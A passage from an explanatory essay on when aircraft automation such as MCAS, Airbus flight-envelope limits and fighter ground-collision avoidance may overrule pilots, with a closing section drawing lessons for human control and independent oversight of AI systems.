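The vibrations may have helped pilots learn faster, but the statistical tests did not confirm this. The design that moved the stick was more promising. Pilots using it lost an average of 316 metres on their first run, compared with 394 metres for pilots without cues. But the results varied so much between pilots, and the groups were so small, that this difference could easily be due to chance.

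Van Baelen and colleagues also measured how far and for how long pilots exceeded the maximum angle of attack. On the first run, pilots with the moving stick did significantly better than those with vibrations. The evidence that they did better than pilots with no cues was weaker (p = 0.1, above the study's threshold of 0.05). The moving stick probably helped, but the experiment does not show by how much.

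The decline after the researchers removed the cues suggests a risk for both manufacturers. A pilot who learns to fly by the force in the stick may do worse when a failure removes that force, just as an Airbus pilot may be slow to start trimming when autotrim stops. Van Baelen and colleagues therefore recommend keeping force guidance available throughout the flight, but this is hard to guarantee if the guidance depends on the same air data as the protections.

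These experiments tested ways of telling pilots about a limit. None compared a hard limit with a soft one on the same aircraft, so they cannot show whether Airbus should make its limits soft. They do suggest that an aircraft could keep a hard limit and still let the pilot feel it.

### How each design handles a mistake

Soft limits are most clearly better when several sensors are wrong at the same time. Boeing's director of flight test told Rogers about cases where lightning had welded both angle-of-attack vanes in place, causing false stall warnings. A hard limit using such data could prevent a pilot from slowing down enough to land. A soft limit would let the pilot slow down despite the false warning, but the pilot would first have to decide that the warning was false.

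The table assumes that each system is active and that the pilot's mistake is to pull too hard.

| | Hard limits (Airbus) | Soft limits (777 and 787) | Original MCAS | Revised MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot errs | The aircraft stops at the limit | The column grows heavier, but the pilot can still stall or overload the aircraft | Nose-down trim makes the column heavier, but the pilot can still stall | The same, with one activation per high-angle event |
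| One sensor errs | The computers normally reject it, though Qantas 72 showed a gap | The computers normally reject it | If MCAS is using that sensor, a high reading can cause repeated nose-down trim | MCAS shuts down if the sensors disagree by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Two sensors agree on a wrong value | They can outvote a correct third, causing a false limit or no protection | The pilot may get a false warning and a heavy column, or no warning | The same as with one, because MCAS uses only one sensor | MCAS may activate once by mistake or fail to activate |
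| How the pilot regains control | Switch off air-data units to leave normal law | Push or pull harder, or disconnect the main flight computers | Use the thumb switches to bring the aircraft back into trim, then use the cutout switches | Use the column, then trim normally |

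## When a machine may overrule its operator

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, were debating whether a machine may overrule its operator long before MCAS. Some hold that whoever is responsible for a flight must keep authority over it. Others reply that this rule leads to deaths when the human is wrong and there is no time for a warning. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, and much of their remaining disagreement depends on how often the machine would be wrong and how much harm its mistakes would do.

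### The pilot in command

Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a report for NASA, argued that captains need the authority to keep a flight safe because they are responsible for its safety. To command, the pilot has to be involved in the operation, and to be involved, the pilot has to be informed. The pilot must also be able to monitor the automation, so it has to behave predictably. Billings wanted the automation to monitor the pilot too, and each to have information about the other's intent.

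The pilot also has to be able to take over because automation fails in ways its designers did not foresee, and people are good at picking a signal out of noise and reasoning by analogy in a new situation. Billings warned against automation that leaves the aircraft in a state the pilot cannot manage once the automation fails.

Billings would let automation take command in situations defined in advance, as long as the pilot could easily override it. He expected designers to let systems that warn of terrain, other aircraft and wind shear act on their own. But he thought no automation should be able to stall or overspeed the aircraft, or fly it into the ground, without the pilot's explicit instruction, and perhaps not even then. One of his examples of automation with too much authority was an engine controller that cut an overspeeding engine to idle without checking whether any other engine was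 running. Like MCAS, the controller followed a rule that made sense only if nothing else had gone wrong.

Billings preferred soft flight limits, and cited a wide-body crew who had banked 50 degrees to avoid a collision. The example gives soft limits less support than it seems to, because the hard limit on an Airbus A350 allows banks of up to 67 degrees.

MCAS broke most of these principles. Pilots were not informed, could not predict it, and could override it with the thumb switches for only five seconds at a time. In a later book, Billings blamed the main problems of aviation automation on complexity, coupling, autonomy and opacity. MCAS had the last three but was not complex. Coupling let one faulty vane cause several problems that seemed separate.

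The principles are less useful when a pilot is in command, has working controls and is wrong. The pilots of Air France 447, for example, had full authority over their aircraft while they held it in a stall.

### What the FAA found in 1996

The FAA's *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), which followed the Nagoya crash, looked at how crews used automation. Pilots often told the FAA team that they did not understand what the automation was doing or what it would do next.

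Its most relevant finding for MCAS was that some pilots who met something abnormal turned the automation on, whereas designers had assumed they would switch it off and fly by hand. At Nagoya the crew engaged the autopilot when they had difficulty holding the approach path, and in March 1995 the crew of an Airbus A310 tried to engage it moments before crashing at Bucharest. The team thought pilots might be losing confidence in their own flying compared with what they believed the automation could do. Twenty-four years after Nagoya, the crew of Ethiopian 302 also tried repeatedly to engage the autopilot.

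The FAA team concluded that designers and regulators needed to reassess their assumptions about pilots, and that training could not be the only permanent fix for a design weakness. It also warned that an autopilot can hide a growing problem, then disconnect when it reaches the limit of its authority. In 1994, an ATR 72 flying in severe icing near Roselawn, Indiana, rolled abruptly as its autopilot disconnected, and the crew could not stop the roll. Handing authority back to the pilot is therefore not always safe, because the aircraft may already be out of control.

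The Flight Safety Foundation (2006) reported that the FAA and an industry group had begun a study to update the 1996 report, and the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013) delivered 29 findings and 18 recommendations. Boeing was already developing MCAS by then, and still assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would respond correctly within seconds.

### The case for taking authority

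Inagaki and Sheridan made their argument with cars. In one of their cases, a driver starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up from behind. A computer can sound a warning, make the steering wheel stiffer (a soft protection), or block the lane change (a hard one). The chance that it prevents the accident is:

hard protection: D × R

soft protection or warning: D × R × Q

D is the probability that the computer detects the driver's action, R the probability that it recognises the danger, and Q the probability that the driver gives way. Q may differ between a warning and a stiff wheel, but it is never more than 1, so the hard protection always prevents at least as many accidents. If D is 0.95, R is 0.99 and Q is 0.7 (invented figures), the hard protection works 94 per cent of the time (D × R) and the soft one 66 per cent (D × R × Q). The same reasoning favours automatic braking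 over a warning when a driver has failed to brake.

The case for letting a machine overrule its operator is stronger when time is short. A computer that waits before judging the situation can collect more data and raise fewer false alarms, but the driver then has less time to act on a warning. At some point a warning comes too late to be useful, and only automatic action can help.

When the lane change is safe, all three kinds of support are equally likely to intervene wrongly, but the consequences differ. A false warning is annoying, and a driver can overcome a stiff wheel. A hard block stops the driver from making a safe manoeuvre, and needless emergency braking could get the car hit from behind.

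In earlier simulator experiments by Inagaki and colleagues, drivers accepted automatic braking but were reluctant to accept a blocked lane change, even though the computer never made a mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but dislike being stopped from doing what they want. They propose letting the human take authority back, which is close to Billings's condition that the pilot be able to override the machine.

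The mathematics depends on two strong assumptions: that the computer's errors about the driver are independent of its errors about the traffic, and that the braking or steering support works properly once triggered. MCAS fits this model badly because the fault that activated it also confused the pilots, making them less likely to respond well, and because each wrong intervention could add to the one before.

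The model gives the chance of a correct intervention when there is danger and the chance of a wrong one when there is none, but not how often danger arises. A designer needs that frequency too, because when danger is rare, even a very reliable machine can be wrong most of the times it acts.

### How often would the machine be wrong?

Suppose an airliner genuinely needs a protection once in 10 million flight hours, and a false sensor reading sets it off once in a million. These rates are illustrative, although the second matches KNKT's rough estimate for the MAX. If g is the rate of genuine need and f the rate of false readings, the share of activations that are false is:

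f / (f + g) = 1 / (1 + 0.1) = 91 per cent

The sensor almost never fails, but the system is needed even more rarely, so ten out of eleven activations are false. If the system were needed as often as the sensor gave a false reading, half the activations would be false. If it were needed ten times as often as the sensor gave a false reading, 9 per cent would be false.

Now suppose the machine acts only when two sensors agree. If the sensors fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in a trillion hours, and only about one activation in 100,000 will be false. But real sensors can fail together, as the frozen vanes on Lufthansa 1829 did. If just 1 per cent of failures affect both sensors in the same way, false activations occur once in 100 million hours and make up 9 per cent of all activations. That is far better than 91 per cent, but shared failures account for almost all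 the remaining risk.

A pilot's sustained opposition is also evidence that an activation is false. Its strength depends on how often pilots also oppose genuine activations, as disoriented pilots may. Suppose pilots keep opposing the machine in 95 per cent of false activations. If they do so in only 10 per cent of genuine ones, their opposition multiplies the odds that the activation is false by 9.5. If they do so in 80 per cent of genuine ones, it multiplies the odds by only about 1.2.

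| Share of activations that are false | Before the pilot responds | After sustained opposition, if pilots are usually well oriented | After sustained opposition, if pilots are often disoriented |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 91% | 99% | 92% |
| Two sensors, with 1% of failures shared | 9% | 49% | 11% |

With only one sensor, the automation should have left control to the pilot before the pilot did anything. With two sensors, an activation is probably correct. If a well-oriented pilot resists it, the probability that it is correct falls to about 50%, but resistance from a disoriented pilot hardly changes that probability.

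Some kinds of pilot opposition are also stronger evidence of a fault than others. Pulling back is weak evidence that a stall protection has activated wrongly, because pulling back too far is the mistake the protection exists to correct. But the captain of Lion Air 610 trimmed against MCAS 21 times in over five minutes and kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet. An aircraft at the angle the left vane reported could hardly have held that altitude. MCAS used neither his resistance nor the aircraft's behaviour, which together were strong evidence that the vane was wrong.

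Probability alone does not settle when a machine should act, because the two errors can do very different amounts of harm. If B is the harm that a genuine activation prevents and H the harm that a false one causes, overruling the pilot does more good than harm when:

g × B > f × H

If false readings are ten times as common as genuine need, the machine is still worth having if a false activation does less than a tenth of the harm that a genuine one prevents. A small correction that prevents a crash when it is needed can easily meet this condition, even if most activations are mistaken.

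The original MCAS did badly on nearly every term. B was small, because the function mainly gave the control column the feel that regulations required. H could be the loss of the aircraft, because nothing limited the total stabilizer movement. The redesign reduced f by comparing the two sensors, and reduced H by limiting how far MCAS could move the stabilizer. Either change alone would have helped, but the limit on movement is more robust because it still works when both sensors are wrong.

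### The fighter that pulls itself up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, overrules fighter pilots with little controversy. NASA began work on it in 1997 and developed it with Lockheed Martin and the US Air Force. American F-16s were using it by early 2015, and Lockheed Martin began adding it to the F-35 in 2019, seven years ahead of schedule.

The system compares the aircraft's position and predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, it warns the pilot. If the pilot does not respond, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up, and returns control once the path is safe. The pilot may be distracted, overloaded, or unconscious from a hard turn, which can drain blood from the brain.

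| | Ground collision avoidance | Original MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | After a warning, when little time remains to avoid the ground | As soon as the sensed angle passes a threshold, without announcing itself |
| How long it acts | Until the aircraft is clear of the ground | Up to about nine seconds, and again after each correction by the pilot |
| How the pilot stops it | By overriding the recovery | With the thumb switches for five seconds, or the cutout switches for good |
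| How it leaves the aircraft | On a safe path | Possibly far out of trim |
| Likely result of a mistake | A needless climb | A dive |

Acting late makes a false activation less likely, because most pilots who are going to pull up have already done so. The pilot has also already been warned by then, which answers the objection that a warning would have been enough. Acting briefly limits the harm. A mistaken pull-up at least takes the aircraft away from the ground, but it can still be dangerous, for instance if another aircraft is just above.

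The question of authority is also easier when the pilot is unconscious, because the machine has no human judgement to overrule. It is harder when the pilot is conscious but disoriented, because the same override that lets a pilot correct the machine's mistake also lets a disoriented pilot keep diving.

The developers credit the system with saving more than ten pilots, and hitting the ground had been the leading cause of death among F-16 pilots. These rescues are good evidence that the system works when pilots need it, but the count leaves out needless pull-ups and crashes that the system failed to prevent. Without those figures, nobody can calculate the share of its activations that were wrong. The system could also miss a mountain because of a wrong position or an error in the terrain map, and a pull-up cannot save an aircraft that is already too low to recover or cannot climb.

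An airliner could not use the design unchanged. It manoeuvres more gently than a fighter, so an automatic recovery would have to start earlier, when the crew might still be about to act. It also flies towards the ground on every approach, which creates more chances for error. Sudden manoeuvres can also injure passengers who are not strapped in, as happened on Qantas 72.

### What writers on AI have taken from MCAS

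Within months of the second crash, the computer scientists Bergstra and Burgess analysed MCAS in *A Promise Theoretic Account of the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm Affair* (2019). They treated it as a set of "promises", statements by people or components about what they will do, and described the problem as feature interaction, in which functions that seem acceptable separately become dangerous together. That description fits the accidents well, because three conditions made each other worse. MCAS used one sensor, pulling the column no longer stopped the trim, and the hand wheel was hard to turn at high speed.

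Bergstra and Burgess claimed that a simple count of promises would have exposed the flaw, because two sensors offered data and MCAS accepted it from only one. A count would have found the dependence on one sensor, but people at Boeing had already noticed it, and the company misjudged its consequences. Bergstra and Burgess also treated the missing AOA DISAGREE message as a deliberate way to avoid overloading pilots, when a software error had caused the omission.

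Normalization of deviance is the process by which people come to accept a breach of safety norms because nothing bad has happened yet. The idea comes from a study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after NASA had grown used to damage to the seals in its booster rockets. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) looks for four organisational mechanisms in the *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and 737 MAX accidents: commercial or schedule pressure, false assurance from past success, failure to get safety information to the right people, and weakening independent oversight. It argues that all four are present at the leading AI companies.

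Its account of the flights contains an important error, the statement that the pilots of both aircraft were "unable to override the system before impact". Although neither crew recovered the aircraft, the flight recorders show that both overrode MCAS. On Ethiopian 302, the cutout switches kept MCAS from moving the stabilizer until the crew restored the electric trim, and on Lion Air 610 the captain repeatedly overrode MCAS with his thumb switches.

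The pilots had a working off switch for MCAS, but the aircraft was still badly mistrimmed after the Ethiopian crew used it. Besides providing an off switch, anyone designing human control over an AI system would need to ask what state the system leaves behind when someone stops it, and whether the operator can recover from there.

The organisational comparison is stronger, since Boeing was under commercial pressure and its own employees did much of the FAA's certification work. Barkett and colleagues see a parallel in AI companies that define and run the safety evaluations meant to constrain their own releases. They recommend outside evaluators who, like the NTSB, can publish their findings, and they recommend new safety evidence for each more capable system. The second recommendation fits MCAS closely, because Boeing made the system much more powerful but kept the hazard rating it had given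 the weaker version.

Normalization of deviance describes MCAS less well than it describes *Challenger*. NASA had seen damaged seals on earlier flights and launched anyway. Before Lion Air 043, which flew the night before the first crash, Boeing had no comparable series of false MCAS activations to get used to. It had, however, grown used to assuming that pilots would react quickly and correctly. The paper also argues that Boeing's engineers knew the risks and that the company's culture overrode them. But when one employee asked about a faulty reading, a colleague wrongly answered that MCAS would shut down. That looks more like a failure to find out than a decision to accept a known danger.

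Barkett and colleagues chose their three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They acknowledge that the cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they end in failure. All three cases ended in disaster, and without similar organisations that faced the same pressures and avoided disaster, the comparison cannot be used to estimate how likely an AI company is to have the same outcome.

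### A fixed rule and a learned judgement

The analogy between MCAS and AI systems is weaker when it comes to how the machines work. MCAS applied a fixed rule to very few measurements. An engineer with the specification could work out on paper what it would do with a false reading of 20 degrees, and Boeing could correct it by changing particular rules. Many AI systems learn from examples and combine many inputs, and they have no single threshold for an engineer to inspect.

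A learned system might have done better on the accident flights, because it could have used the other vane, the airspeed, the steady altitude and the captain's repeated trimming, all of which pointed to a false reading. But its designers could not easily list the conditions in which it would act wrongly, so they would have to estimate f mainly by testing. If a system runs for n hours without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on its hourly failure rate is about 3/n. Showing that it fails less than once in 10 million hours would therefore take about 30 million hours without a failure, and retraining the system could make the earlier test results unreliable.

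On Qantas 72, a fixed rule failed in a situation that nobody had thought to test. This problem is worse when nobody can read the rule.

Adding a second copy of the same learned system would not help much either, because both copies will tend to make the same mistake on the same input. Similarly, the MAX's two flight computers would both accept a false angle that passed the sensor comparison. A useful check needs different information or a different method.

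A human check is more informative when the operator has evidence the machine lacks. The Lion Air captain's resistance to MCAS was informative because he could feel the aircraft and see instruments that MCAS did not use. An operator who knows only what the machine displays adds much less information, whether that operator agrees with the machine or resists it.
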